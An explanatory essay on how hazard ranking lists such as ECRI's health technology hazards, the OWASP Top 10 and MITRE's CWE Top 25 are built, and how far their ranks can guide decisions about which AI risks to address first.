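# Hazard ranking lists as evidence for deciding which AI risks to address first

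## What is a hazard ranking list, and what question does it answer?

A hazard ranking list is a published list that puts sources of possible harm in order of importance, so that people who cannot deal with all of them at once know where to start. Hospitals use such lists to decide which equipment problems to investigate, and software companies use them to decide which programming mistakes to look for. Government agencies use related lists to decide which security flaws to repair first. Researchers have recently begun to rank the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) in a similar way.

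A hazard's rank on a list is evidence only about what the list's makers counted or judged, which is often something other than how dangerous the hazard is. They may have asked which hazards turn up most often, which ones attackers have already used, or which ones a hospital should look at this year. Readers can easily mistake a high rank for "most dangerous", so anyone who wants to use a list has to know the rule that produced it.

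### Hazard, risk and the scales people measure them on

A loose handrail on the stairs of a block of flats is a hazard. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". Harm is the injury itself, such as a tenant's sprained wrist or broken hip. Severity is how bad the injury is, likelihood is the chance that it happens, and risk combines the two.

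ISO/IEC split the likelihood further, into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the handrail, these are how many people lean on it, how likely it is to give way under one of them, and how likely that person is to regain their balance. So a hazard has no fixed risk. The same rail is a bigger risk in a block of retired tenants than in a student hall, because an older tenant is less likely to recover from the stumble and more likely to break a bone in the fall. A published list gives a hazard the same rank for every reader, even though their buildings differ.

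People blur these terms in ordinary speech. They call smoking a health risk, meaning a cause of disease, and they also call lung cancer a risk, meaning the disease. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) distinguishes five common technical meanings. The standard one in many disciplines is expected harm, which is the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by a measure of its severity. If a loose rail has a 2% chance of causing a fall in a given year, and the tenant would lose 100 days of good health from a fall, the expected harm is two days a year. This use of the word entered risk analysis with a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. Some analysts regard it as the only correct one, while several philosophers object that it leaves out things a risk assessment should contain. This disagreement matters for ranking because, measured by expected harm, one death and a long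 run of bruises are equal whenever the totals match.

Most people who inspect staircases don't have numbers like these, so they write "low", "medium" or "high" instead. The *Risk Lexicon* (2021) from OPSS, the UK's product safety regulator, allows either numbers or words for probability. The words form an ordinal scale, which means the levels have an order but no fixed distance between them. A caretaker who grades a bruise "low", a broken hip "medium" and a death "high" has the order right but hasn't recorded how much worse a death is than a broken hip. Replacing the words with 1, 2 and 3 adds no information, though it makes arithmetic tempting.

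The last term is the base rate, the share of all items that have the property of interest. Suppose a housing association has 1,000 loose handrails and 20 of them cause a fall within a year. The base rate is 2%. If an inspector marks 100 rails as urgent and two of them cause falls, the inspector has done no better than picking at random. If ten cause falls, the inspector has found half of the dangerous rails and five times as many as expected by chance, but the other 90 urgent rails have still hurt nobody. When harm is rare, even a useful ranking can have mostly false alarms near the top, so the only fair way to judge it is against the base rate.

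### Three ways to make a list

Some lists come from a panel that weighs stated criteria without a fixed formula. One such expert-judgement list is *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026* (2026), by the American patient-safety organisation ECRI. ECRI says it chose the topics that it judges to need attention now, which are "not necessarily the most frequently reported problems" or the ones with the worst consequences.

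A formula-based list ranks hazards by applying a published rule to recorded data. The main example uses two terms from software security. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public numbering system with one record for each vulnerability, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE*. A vulnerability is a flaw in a particular product that an attacker could use. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a dictionary of the types of mistake that cause vulnerabilities. One entry in MITRE's *New to CWE* concerns passwords written into a program's source code by a developer, where administrators cannot change them. If these systems covered housing, "loose handrail" would be a CWE entry, and the loose handrail on the third floor of 12 Mill Street would be a CVE record.

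MITRE, the American nonprofit that runs the CWE and CVE schemes, publishes the CWE Top 25, a ranking of types of software mistake. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) scores each type by multiplying how often it lay behind a recorded vulnerability by the average severity of those vulnerabilities. The 2025 data came from 39,080 CVE records. The OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of risks in web applications, combines calculation with a survey of practitioners.

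A catalogue of confirmed events does not rank its items. It includes an item only when there is evidence that the item has caused harm or that someone has used it in an attack. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps such a catalogue for software vulnerabilities, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* lists the conditions for entry as a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. Federal civilian agencies must deal with every entry by a deadline, so inclusion, rather than rank, determines what they must address.

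These methods require very different amounts of proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the choice of how much to require as a balance between two errors, believing in a danger that doesn't exist and missing one that does. Scientists mostly try to avoid false alarms. An airline that suspects an engine defect is right to do the opposite, because a delayed flight does far less harm than a crash. CISA's evidence rule keeps false alarms out of the catalogue, but it also leaves out any attack that nobody has documented. An expert panel can act on a suspicion, and will sometimes be wrong. A formula's results have the same gaps as the records it uses.

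So two lists can disagree about the same mistakes. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks cross-site request forgery third and missing authorisation fourth. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended. Missing authorisation means that a program fails to check whether a user is allowed to do what they request. MITRE counts no vulnerabilities of either kind in the KEV catalogue, compared with seven for the top-ranked mistake. Attackers may have had little use for those flaws, or they may have used them without leaving reliable evidence, and the two lists together are not enough to tell which.

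### Four meanings of "top"

The disagreement would remain even with better records, because "top hazard" can mean at least four things: the most frequent, the worst if it happens, the one with the largest expected harm, or the one most worth acting on now. Suppose the housing association has three hazards and £5,000 to spend on one of them. The figures are invented.

| Hazard | Incidents per year | Days of health lost per incident | Expected days lost per year | Days saved per year by spending £5,000 |
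|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icy entrance steps | 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Loose handrails | 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Leaking boilers | 0.1 | 15,000 | 1,500 | 600 |

A boiler leak happens once in ten years and kills someone, with a loss of about 41 years of life. Ranking by frequency puts the steps first, then the handrails, then the boilers, and ranking by severity reverses that order. Ranking by expected harm puts the handrails first, then the boilers, then the steps. The last column reverses the expected harm order to steps, boilers, handrails, because grit prevents four slips in five, carbon monoxide alarms prevent two deaths in five, and £5,000 replaces only a tenth of the handrails. The association could publish any of these four orders as "our top three hazards" without giving a false figure.

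The third ordering, like any list based on past events, is least reliable for rare, severe hazards such as the boiler leaks. Leaks are so rare that ten years of records have about a one-in-three chance of containing none. An analyst using those records would give the boilers an expected harm of zero and rank them last. Two leaks in the same ten years would instead double the earlier figure to 3,000 days and put the boilers first. Frequent, mild hazards don't have this problem, because a few more or fewer slips hardly change the total.

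Of the lists above, the CWE Top 25 comes closest to ranking by expected harm, but it measures frequency by how often a mistake appears in the vulnerability records, not by how often anyone is harmed by it. ECRI's "attention now" is the fourth meaning, as is the approach in the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's 1977 *Policy on establishing priorities for Commission action*. The Commission treats the frequency and severity of injuries as major criteria, then considers how many of those injuries its own action could prevent and at what cost. Other things being equal, it ranks a product higher if dealing with it would take fewer of the Commission's resources. It also gives priority to products that have injured few people so far if there is reason to expect many injuries later, and usually to dangers that affect children, the elderly and disabled people. The commissioners do not commit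 to any single number, and they set the final priorities by majority vote.

That flexibility makes a voted list harder to dispute than a calculated one, because there is no sum to redo. A critic has to argue with the voters about how much an injury to a child, or a future injury, should count.

Even ranking measures by how worthwhile they are is not enough to decide how to spend a budget. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, argued that buying measures from the top of a priority list until the money runs out does not achieve the greatest benefit when their effects are uncertain and tend to succeed or fail together. For example, gritting the steps and heating the path to the door both help only in a cold winter. An owner who spends the whole budget on these two because they rank first and second gets nothing from it in a mild winter, and might have done better buying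 one of them and some boiler alarms.

### Why people concerned with AI look to such lists

People have documented far more AI risks than any laboratory or agency could work on at once. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier review that found 1,725 documented risks in 74 frameworks and sorted most of them into 24 groups. Some of these risks, such as privacy violations, discriminatory outputs and deepfake fraud, already harm people daily. Others have not yet caused any observed harm, which makes their likelihood hard to check. Forecasters in one tournament put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at roughly 3%, and no record of past events could confirm or refute that figure.

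Standard guidance on risk management also calls for an order of priority. In *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns that trying to eliminate every risk can waste scarce resources. It says an organisation should give "the most urgent prioritization" to the risks it finds highest in its own context of use. For extreme cases, NIST uses a threshold instead of a ranking. If severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until the developer can manage those risks.

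Saeri and colleagues summarise the advice of ISO 31000, an international standard for organisations of every kind, as ranking risks by expected harm (likelihood-weighted impact) and dividing effort in proportion. ISO's *Risk management* (2018) defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", so an organisation that follows the definition will naturally start with its own objectives. A company could apply it carefully and still rank a lawsuit above a larger harm to strangers, if protecting them is not one of its objectives. This is one reason to want a public list as well as a private one.

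Neither document ranks the risks, and both leave that to the organisation. NIST concede that there is no agreed, reliable way to measure AI risk. They add that being unable to measure a risk does not mean it is high or low.

### What a ranking has to withstand

Four tests help to show how far we can rely on a rank. The simplest is whether two competent assessors who apply the same rule to the same hazard give it the same rank. If they don't, the rank depends partly on who did the assessing.

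Prediction is harder to test than agreement, because we have to wait to see which hazards cause harm. Items near the top of the list should cause more harm than items near the bottom, by a margin that the base rate does not explain. Raters can agree on a list that fails this test, as would happen if every inspector in the housing association graded handrails by the colour of the paint.

Careful ranking also cannot make up for hazards that the list's makers left out. In July 2025 the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI framework, according to the notice now posted above NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The revision is still in progress. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed put false information among the five most severe AI risks. An organisation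 that took its starting list from the revised framework could rank every item well and never consider one of those five risks.

Finally, a list matters only if some institution acts differently because of it. Acting on a list can also make its scores less reliable, since people whose budget depends on a score have a reason to improve the score. NIST includes gaming among the known pitfalls of measuring AI risk. Lists also vary greatly in their power to compel action. A federal directive backs CISA's catalogue, whereas ECRI cannot order hospitals to act, so the influence of its ten hazards depends on whether hospital staff find the panel's judgement worth following.

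## How does ECRI choose its ten health technology hazards each year?

ECRI starts with nominations from its own staff. Engineers, scientists, clinicians and safety analysts propose topics based on the research literature and what they have seen while investigating incidents, testing devices in ECRI's laboratory and observing hospitals. They also draw on conversations with people who use, maintain, buy and sell the equipment, and on thousands of problem reports. Hospitals send some of these reports to the Problem Reporting Network, which ECRI has run since 1972, and share others with its patient safety organisation, a federally certified body that analyses reports of things going wrong in care.

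Specialists from across ECRI and its affiliates, along with outside advisers, then review the nominations and pick a top ten. ECRI treats their choices as feedback and weighs six criteria when it produces the final list. In *Alarms #1 tech risk despite focus, according to ECRI* (2013), Rob Schluth, a project officer who works on the list, said that the group researches a master list of topics and then votes, and that the order of the ten comes from ECRI's "internal judgment".

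The public brief for 2026 gives no vote totals or weights, so a reader cannot tell how far the first hazard ranked ahead of the second, or which hazard came eleventh. The full report, which has more detail on each hazard and step-by-step recommendations, is for members of ECRI's programmes.

### Six criteria and one requirement

The brief does set out the criteria, each as one or more questions.

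| Criterion | What ECRI asks |
|---|---|
| Severity | How likely is the hazard to cause serious injury or death? |
| Frequency | How likely is the hazard, and does it occur often? |
| Breadth | Will many facilities meet it, or will its effects spread to many people? |
| Insidiousness | Is it hard to recognise, and could it set off further errors before anyone notices? |
| Public profile | Will it attract publicity, bad press for the hospital, or the attention of regulators? |
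| Preventability | Can people act now to prevent or reduce it, and would more awareness help? |

The fifth hazard for 2026 illustrates several of these criteria. Many devices share the same type of connector, so nurses sometimes connect a tube to the wrong line. Patients have died when liquid food ran into a vein. ECRI listed the problem because people report such mix-ups, the consequences can be severe, and manufacturers already sell connectors that fit only the right line. US hospitals have been slow to adopt these connectors.

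Every hazard on the list must be preventable to some degree. Beyond that, any one of the other five criteria can justify including it, so a hazard can qualify because it is deadly, common, or in the news. Far more than ten hazards almost certainly meet these requirements, so the selection depends mostly on the panel's judgement. Two hazards may also have qualified for quite different reasons, in which case their ranks do not reflect a common measure.

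The preventability requirement keeps the list practical, since a hospital gains little from reading about a danger that nobody can reduce. But it also excludes grave hazards with no known remedy, so a hazard's absence from the list does not show that it is minor. The requirement is probably easy to meet, because ECRI counts greater awareness as a form of prevention.

Public profile is the oddest of the six criteria because it asks, among other things, whether an affected hospital is likely to receive negative attention, which would harm the hospital rather than the patient. Schluth defended this in 2013 by saying that a problem that could put a hospital on the front page is important to deal with for that reason. A hospital director may well agree, but someone who wants to know which devices injure the most people should treat a high rank with more caution, because the problems that attract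 press coverage aren't always the ones that matter most to patients.

ECRI also restricts the list to generic hazards, which are problems with a type of technology rather than faults in particular models. For example, the fourth entry for 2026 concerns recall notices that fail to reach people who manage diabetes at home. The back of the brief lists 24 alerts from the past three years about specific glucose monitors, insulin pumps and their apps. A hospital that wants to know whether its own pumps are faulty needs those alerts rather than the top ten.

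### Why a hazard can fall without getting safer

ECRI warns that most hazards dropped from the list persist. Inadequate instructions for cleaning reusable devices ranked second in 2024, dropped out in 2025 and came back seventh in 2026. ECRI says the instructions were still incomplete or impractical and hospitals were still struggling with them. Surgical objects left inside patients made the list in 2009 and 2010, then did not return until 2014. Schluth explained that for a couple of years the topic had not been pressing enough to displace another.

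Cybersecurity has been on the list every year since 2015, and its recent positions show how much a rank can move.

| Edition | Highest-ranked entry specifically about cybersecurity | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Ransomware and other threats | 1 |
| 2019 | Hackers exploiting remote access | 1 |
| 2020 | Connected devices in the home | 7 |
| 2021 | Third-party software components | 7 |
| 2022 | Attacks that disrupt care | 1 |
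| 2023 | Cloud-based clinical systems | 5 |
| 2024 | Ransomware | 6 |
| 2025 | Vulnerable technology vendors | 3 |
| 2026 | Old devices without security updates | 8 |

ECRI chose a different part of the hacking problem to write about each year. That probably explains why the problem ranked much lower in 2020 than in 2019 and much higher again by 2022, since hospitals' safety from hackers is unlikely to have changed so much. Ransomware, malicious software that locks a hospital's files until the hospital pays, ranked first in 2018 and sixth in 2024, though ECRI's title for the 2024 entry still called it a critical threat. The way ECRI divides up the subject also affects the rankings. In 2026, cyberattacks ranked eighth but also appeared among the causes of the second hazard, a sudden loss of access to electronic systems, so their rank understates how prominent they are.

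For these reasons, a change in rank from one edition to the next is very weak evidence of a change in risk. ECRI doesn't claim otherwise, but it presents the list to the press as the year's "most significant" hazards, and a headline writer who sees only that phrase will miss the qualification in the brief.

### AI at the top of the list

ECRI ranked weak governance of AI in medical technologies fifth on its 2024 list, according to its press release *Challenges with home-use medical devices for patients and caregivers*. It ranked AI-enabled health technologies first for 2025 (*Artificial intelligence tops 2025 health technology hazards list*) and the misuse of AI chatbots first for 2026 (*Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*).

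The AI entries describe different hazards, so they don't show a single hazard climbing the list and staying there. The 2024 entry was about how well institutions oversee AI. The 2025 entry covered AI tools across healthcare, from diagnosis to appointment scheduling. The 2026 entry is about people putting medical questions to general-purpose chatbots, which regulators do not treat as medical devices. The 2026 list has no entry devoted to AI-enabled devices. Given ECRI's warning about dropped topics, this is no reason to think those devices have become safer. ECRI also publishes an annual list of patient safety concerns, and its *AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access* reports that AI also ranked first on that list in 2026, for its use in diagnosis.

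ECRI tested only widely available chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The Betsy Lehman Center, the Massachusetts patient safety agency, reports in *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026* that ECRI deliberately excluded products built for health, including ChatGPT Health and Open Evidence, a tool for physicians that draws on medical journals. The chatbots' first place on the list is therefore not evidence about how safe those products are.

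When ECRI tested chatbots, they suggested wrong diagnoses, recommended unnecessary tests and invented body parts, all in the tone of an expert. When asked, one chatbot wrongly said that a return electrode could go over a patient's shoulder blade. The electrode is a pad that carries electric current out of the body during some kinds of surgery, and a badly placed one can burn the patient.

These examples show that general chatbots can give dangerous advice and that the advice can be hard to recognise as wrong, which is what ECRI means by insidiousness. ECRI's public documents don't show how often this happens, because they give no error rate or count of injured patients. The press release cites an OpenAI estimate that more than 40 million people a day turn to ChatGPT for health information, which is good evidence of breadth. If 40 million people each asked one question a day, there would be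 4,000 dangerous answers a day if one in 10,000 were dangerous, but only four if one in ten million were. The examples are compatible with either rate. The tests also predate the list's release in January 2026, and the companies have since released newer models.

Even a count of bad chatbot answers would not show how patients would fare without chatbots. ECRI expects more patients to rely on chatbots as costs rise and clinics close, and it accepts that chatbots can be helpful. For a patient who can't see a doctor, a chatbot should be compared with a web search or no advice at all. The title of ECRI's entry refers to the misuse of chatbots, and ECRI does not say that they are inherently dangerous.

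In August 2026 ECRI said that healthcare has no central system for tracking how often AI tools produce misleading outputs or how often those outputs reach a patient. It had surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. Thirty-one per cent had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

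The many "unsure" answers suggest that a lot of errors go unnoticed. The survey is too small and informal to give a rate for hospitals in general. It also covered AI tools other than chatbots, and respondents most often encountered "ambient scribes", which listen to a consultation and write the notes. Seven months before it published these figures, ECRI had already ranked chatbot misuse first, so the ranking reflects a judgement that the hazard is urgent, made without a count of the harm.

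### The alarm rankings and the Joint Commission

Alarms on bedside equipment are the best-documented case of a hazard on ECRI's list that hospitals were later required to address. Monitors and pumps sound so often that staff stop noticing them or turn them down. Alarm hazards appeared on every list from the first onwards, and AJMC's *Alarm Hazards Remain Top Safety Concern in Hospitals* reported that the 2015 edition was the fourth in a row to rank them first.

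During that run, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, warned about the problem in *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (April 2013). That June it approved a National Patient Safety Goal on alarms, and hospitals had to start complying in January 2014. A version of the requirement still appears in the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), which took effect in January 2026.

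The order of events fits the idea that the list led to the goal, and there is also direct evidence that the Joint Commission knew about the list and used it. The April warning cites ECRI's rankings, and five of its recommendations match advice from both ECRI and a medical instrumentation association. George Mills of the Joint Commission, explaining the new goal in 24x7's *Taming Clinical Alarm Hazard*, said "We see the ECRI top 10 report".

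But the Joint Commission had other reasons to act. Its own database held 98 alarm-related events from January 2009 to June 2012, and 80 of them ended in death. A Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database held reports of 566 alarm-related deaths over five and a half years. The warning also retells a *Boston Globe* story about a man with a head injury whose alarms sounded for about an hour before staff responded. According to Healthcare Risk Management's *TJC issues NPSG on clinical alarms*, the goal was one result of an effort that the Joint Commission and other groups began in October 2011. ECRI had been reporting on alarm dangers since 2007 and had consistently ranked alarms first or second, but the goal took until 2013, which suggests that a high rank was not enough by itself. The list probably helped to keep attention on alarms, but the goal might well have come without it.

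The Joint Commission also influenced ECRI's ranking. When ECRI announced its 2014 list, it gave three reasons for keeping alarms first: how common the problem was, how badly it could hurt patients, and the increased attention alarms would receive from the Joint Commission in the coming year (ECRI Institute, 2013). The public profile criterion allows ECRI to consider such attention, but this means that its 2014 ranking and the Joint Commission's goal are not two independent signs of danger. ECRI also mentioned in the announcement that it offered a consulting service to review hospitals' alarm management. ECRI has strict conflict-of-interest rules, and nothing suggests that the service affected the ranking. Still, selling help with hazards gives ECRI another reason to publish how it ranks them.

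It is harder to say whether patients benefited. Three years after the goal took effect, the ECRI Institute's *Alarm Management Resources List* (2017) noted that experts did not widely agree on best practice. The 2013 warning estimated that 85% to 99% of alarm signals needed no clinical response. A recent review of intensive care units, *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, still reports up to 94%. These estimates come from different studies and don't form a trend, but they give no sign that the problem of unnecessary alarms has gone away.

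A hospital could also have become safer without becoming quieter, for example by making sure that somebody answers the few alarms that matter. Deaths would be a better measure, but the records are too incomplete to use. The Joint Commission cautioned in 2013 that hospitals report such events voluntarily, that its database holds only a small proportion of them, and that the data should not be used to draw conclusions about trends. ECRI says that its list has shaped policies, training and investment decisions worldwide. The alarm case makes it credible that the list has had some influence on policy, but doesn't show that this reduced harm.

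### Judgement instead of counting

ECRI does not rank hazards by the number of reports it receives, though doing so would avoid much of this uncertainty. It wants to identify trends "before they become widespread threats", and a hazard adds to the count only after it has hurt people and somebody has reported it. ECRI also has reason to doubt that harm is reliably reported, since its 2026 list of patient safety concerns ranks the failure to recognise and report harm fifth.

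ECRI's *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2014* (2017) describes that year's list as a mix of hazards that were already occurring regularly, hazards that were likely to become more common as technology changed, and familiar dangers that people needed reminding about. Radiation in hybrid operating rooms, which combine surgery with large imaging machines, ranked fifth. Few hospitals had such a room, and Schluth described the risks as new and unknown. A count of past injuries would not have put this hazard in the top ten, but the warning could be more useful to a hospital about to build a hybrid room than to one that had already learned from its own accidents.

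This is a good argument for including emerging hazards but a weaker one for trusting the order, because trust in forecasts should depend on how often they turn out right. Checking ECRI's record would mean taking an old list and comparing the harm later caused by the hazards it called emerging with the harm caused by the nominations the panel rejected. The public brief reports no such comparison, and outsiders can't make one because it doesn't list the rejected nominations. It also doesn't report whether a second panel, given the same nominations and criteria, would choose a similar ten.

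ECRI tells hospitals that some of the ten hazards won't apply to them, and that they should judge hazards in their own buildings by the same criteria. It also suggests comparing the list with their internal risk registers to see where they are most exposed. In 2013 it offered a questionnaire for each hazard that gave a hospital or department its own rating of low, medium or high. A hospital that follows this advice can use the list as ten questions to ask, and whether a hazard ranks third or seventh hardly matters.

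ECRI lacked reports of AI errors and near misses when it ranked chatbots first, but its Problem Reporting Network now accepts them, and the network's reports feed into the annual list. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reported in November that the first of these reports had arrived. ECRI also has an FDA contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in everyday hospital use, though its chief executive gave no timetable. The 2027 list will be the first that can draw on the expanded network's reports of AI errors. It had not appeared by early December 2026, which is not unusual, since ECRI has released recent editions between December and the end of January.

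## How are the OWASP Top 10 and the CWE Top 25 calculated?

ECRI relies on judgement partly because hospitals report so little of the harm that occurs. Much more data is available on software. Security companies test millions of web applications, and software makers and researchers publish tens of thousands of vulnerability records a year. The OWASP Top 10 and the CWE Top 25 both start from such data, but OWASP counts the applications that contain a given type of mistake, while MITRE, which produces the CWE list, counts the vulnerability records traced to it. Both organisations' decisions about labels and groups can also move an item up or down without any change in the software.

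### Counting applications

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit that relies heavily on volunteers. The eighth edition of its list, *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), draws on donated test results for more than 2.8 million applications. The donors include makers of automated testing tools, such as Veracode and Semgrep, and firms whose staff manually attack clients' websites to find flaws. The data cover software that somebody chose to test and mistakes that the donors know how to find, so they aren't a random sample of the web.

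For each year from 2021, OWASP asked donors how many applications they had tested and how many of these had at least one instance of a given CWE. An application with 4,000 instances of a flaw therefore counts the same as an application with four. OWASP chose this rule because a human tester who finds the same flaw on every page of a site tends to write it up once, while an automated tool lists every instance. A count of instances would partly reflect which donors used automated tools.

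The donated results covered 589 CWEs, compared with almost 400 in 2021 and about 30 in 2017. OWASP spent several months sorting them into categories of no more than 40 CWEs each, by root cause where it could. The ten published categories contain 248 CWEs in total. OWASP prefers categories to single CWEs because some mistakes are possible only in certain programming languages, and because different testers file the same flaw under different CWEs.

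Grouping weaknesses into categories makes a rank less dependent on how testers label them, but also less informative. The injection category, ranked fifth, includes cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in another visitor's browser. It also includes SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the site carries them out. OWASP describes cross-site scripting as frequent with a low impact, and SQL injection as infrequent with a high impact. A developer can't tell from the category's rank which of the two to look for first.

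To measure severity, OWASP took scores for ease of attack and technical impact from about 175,000 CVE records and averaged them for each CWE. OWASP's description of the method doesn't include a formula for combining these averages with the share of applications affected. The ranking doesn't follow that share alone, since cryptographic failures appeared in 3.80% of applications on average but ranked fourth, below security misconfiguration, which appeared in 3.00% and ranked second.

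### Two places decided by survey

Researchers may identify a new kind of weakness years before anyone can test for it reliably across thousands of applications. OWASP therefore fills only eight of the ten places from test data and uses a survey of security practitioners and developers for the other two. In 2025, the survey helped put software supply chain failures third and kept logging and alerting failures ninth.

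A supply chain failure reaches an application through something its developers rely on, such as a free component from the internet or the tools that assemble the program. OWASP widened this category from its sixth-ranked 2021 entry, which covered outdated components. The wider category has the fewest occurrences of any category in the test data. In Stack Overflow's *Making the OWASP top ten in the vibe code era* (2026), Tanya Janca, one of the list's lead authors, says that the team lacked the data to support the wider category fully, so she proposed asking the community. Half of the respondents ranked it first, according to Socket (2025), a software security company.

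The low count may reflect limited testing more than how rare supply chain failures are. OWASP itself attributes it to the difficulty of testing. Socket also reports that the category had the highest average incidence rate, at 5.19%, which is consistent with a low count if donors tested few applications for these failures but often found them when they did. The category also has the highest average scores for ease of attack and impact, but this evidence is weaker because Socket counts only 11 CVE records for the category.

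Better testing may never produce much data on logging failures. If a website keeps no record of failed logins, an attacker can try thousands of passwords without anyone noticing, but the missing record doesn't itself let the attacker in. OWASP's *A09:2021* (2021) explains that testers often have to interview staff or ask whether they detected the test attack. That edition found only 242 CVE records for the category, and logging made that list because of the survey too. OWASP expects the data always to underrepresent logging failures. A list made from test data alone might well omit a problem that makes other break-ins harder to stop.

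The vote is good evidence of what specialists worry about, and weaker evidence of how often those problems occur. Practitioners are worth asking because they know about incidents that their employers never publish. But they also read the same headlines, and some presumably learned the subject from earlier editions of the Top 10. Janca herself complains that security companies report supply chain attacks when, in her view, the attacker had compromised an individual developer.

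The authors used their own judgement to decide the tenth place. "Mishandling of exceptional conditions" (a program reacts badly to errors) was nearly tied in the data with lack of resilience (a program can't stay up or recover). Janca argued that fixing error handling would also solve most resilience problems, while fixing resilience would do nothing for error handling, and her colleagues agreed. Like ECRI's preventability criterion, her argument concerns what is worth fixing rather than which problem does more harm.

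### A warning with no data behind it

The 2025 edition also has a supplement of issues outside the ten. One is "Inappropriate Trust in AI Generated Code ('Vibe Coding')", according to longform.social's *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list*. Vibe coding means letting an AI model write a program and accepting the result with little or no checking. When Janca proposed the entry, her colleagues replied that there was "literally zero data in our data set that supports this". They relented because the document exists to raise awareness, the entry would not take one of the ten places, and the lack of data would be stated in the text.

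Janca says OWASP had to redo the 2017 list after the community noticed that one entry's recommended solution matched a team member's new product. Critics also complained at the time that no data supported the entry.

Donors of test results report that an application contains a flaw such as SQL injection, but not whether a person or an AI model wrote the faulty line. The absence of data is therefore not evidence that AI-generated code is safe. Janca would like companies' internal reports on their security incidents, which might show who or what wrote the code, but companies seldom write such reports and are reluctant to share them.

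She cites papers that found AI-generated code insecure, and her own experience, instead of test data. She once asked an AI model to translate 80 training examples into another programming language. It removed her error handling from at least one of them, which she discovered in front of the client. Her story shows that the problem exists, but not whether AI-generated code has more flaws than the human code it replaces. She adds that the models have improved, so any figure from 2025 would soon be out of date.

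### The CWE Top 25 formula

Unlike OWASP, MITRE publishes its whole formula, which puts frequency and severity on a scale from 0 to 1 before multiplying them:

Frequency = (records for this weakness − fewest for any weakness) ÷ (most for any weakness − fewest for any weakness)

Severity = (average CVSS score for this weakness − lowest CVSS score) ÷ (highest CVSS score − lowest CVSS score)

Score = frequency × severity × 100

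Suppose the counts in one year's data range from 0 to 5,000 and the CVSS severity scores from 2 to 10. A weakness with 4,000 records and an average CVSS score of 6.0 has a frequency of 0.8 and a severity of 0.5, so it scores 40. A weakness with 200 records and an average of 9.5 has a frequency of 0.04 and a severity of about 0.94, so it scores 3.75. Even if all 200 records had the maximum CVSS score, the second weakness would score only 4. At its current average severity, it would need more than 2,100 records to outscore the first.

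Real lists show the same pattern, as these entries from MITRE's *2021 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2021) illustrate.

| Rank in 2021 | Weakness | Records | Average CVSS | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cross-site scripting | 3,564 | 5.80 | 46.84 |
| 5 | Operating system command injection | 833 | 8.71 | 19.55 |
| 30 | Expression language injection | 128 | 9.05 | 3.14 |

MITRE published scores for 40 weaknesses that year. Cross-site scripting ranked second despite having the lowest average severity of the 40. Expression language injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the small formulas a website uses to build its pages, had the highest average severity but did not make the Top 25.

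In *Measurements of the Most Significant Software Security Weaknesses*, Galhardo, Mell and colleagues (2020) tested how much frequency determines the order of MITRE's ranking. They applied MITRE's formula to 17,308 vulnerabilities from 2019 and compared the result with a ranking by frequency alone, for every list length up to 124. The two lists never differed by more than three entries. At a length of 20, they contained the same weaknesses, including only one of the ten most severe. MITRE's score had a correlation of at least 0.97 with frequency and at most 0.25 with severity.

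This happens because a few weaknesses have thousands of records and most have very few, while the average severities lie fairly close together. If one of two multiplied quantities varies far more than the other, it largely determines the order. Galhardo and colleagues proposed taking the logarithm of the record count twice, which shrinks large numbers much more than small ones, and stretching the severities to fill the whole range from 0 to 1.

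In the invented example, the double logarithm alone would change the frequencies from 0.8 and 0.04 to about 0.99 and 0.78, and the rare weakness would score higher, 73 to 49. On the 2019 data, SQL injection rose from sixth on MITRE's list to first among specific weaknesses. Cross-site scripting, second on MITRE's list, was not in the new top 20.

MITRE accepted the criticism but kept the formula. In 2021 it said it would investigate alternatives and might adopt one the following year. MITRE's *Supplemental Details* (2022) reports that a trial of the new formula moved several weaknesses down by more than ten places, and lists the preference for frequency among the method's limitations. The original formula still appears in MITRE's *2023 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2023) and in the 2025 edition. MITRE says it lets rare weaknesses score low because "if developers are not making a particular mistake",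 the list should not highlight it.

That is a good reason to give a low score to a mistake nobody makes. But it doesn't establish how far a rare, severe mistake should rank below a common, mild one, and it depends on the assumption that mistakes with few records are rarely made. MITRE itself notes that researchers and their tools are much better at finding some weaknesses than others, and that the records usually leave out flaws in online services and companies' internal software. The formula also favours coding errors over design flaws, because a single application can contain many cross-site scripting flaws but only one weak login system, even if that one exposes everything. OWASP avoids this last distortion by counting affected applications instead of individual flaws.

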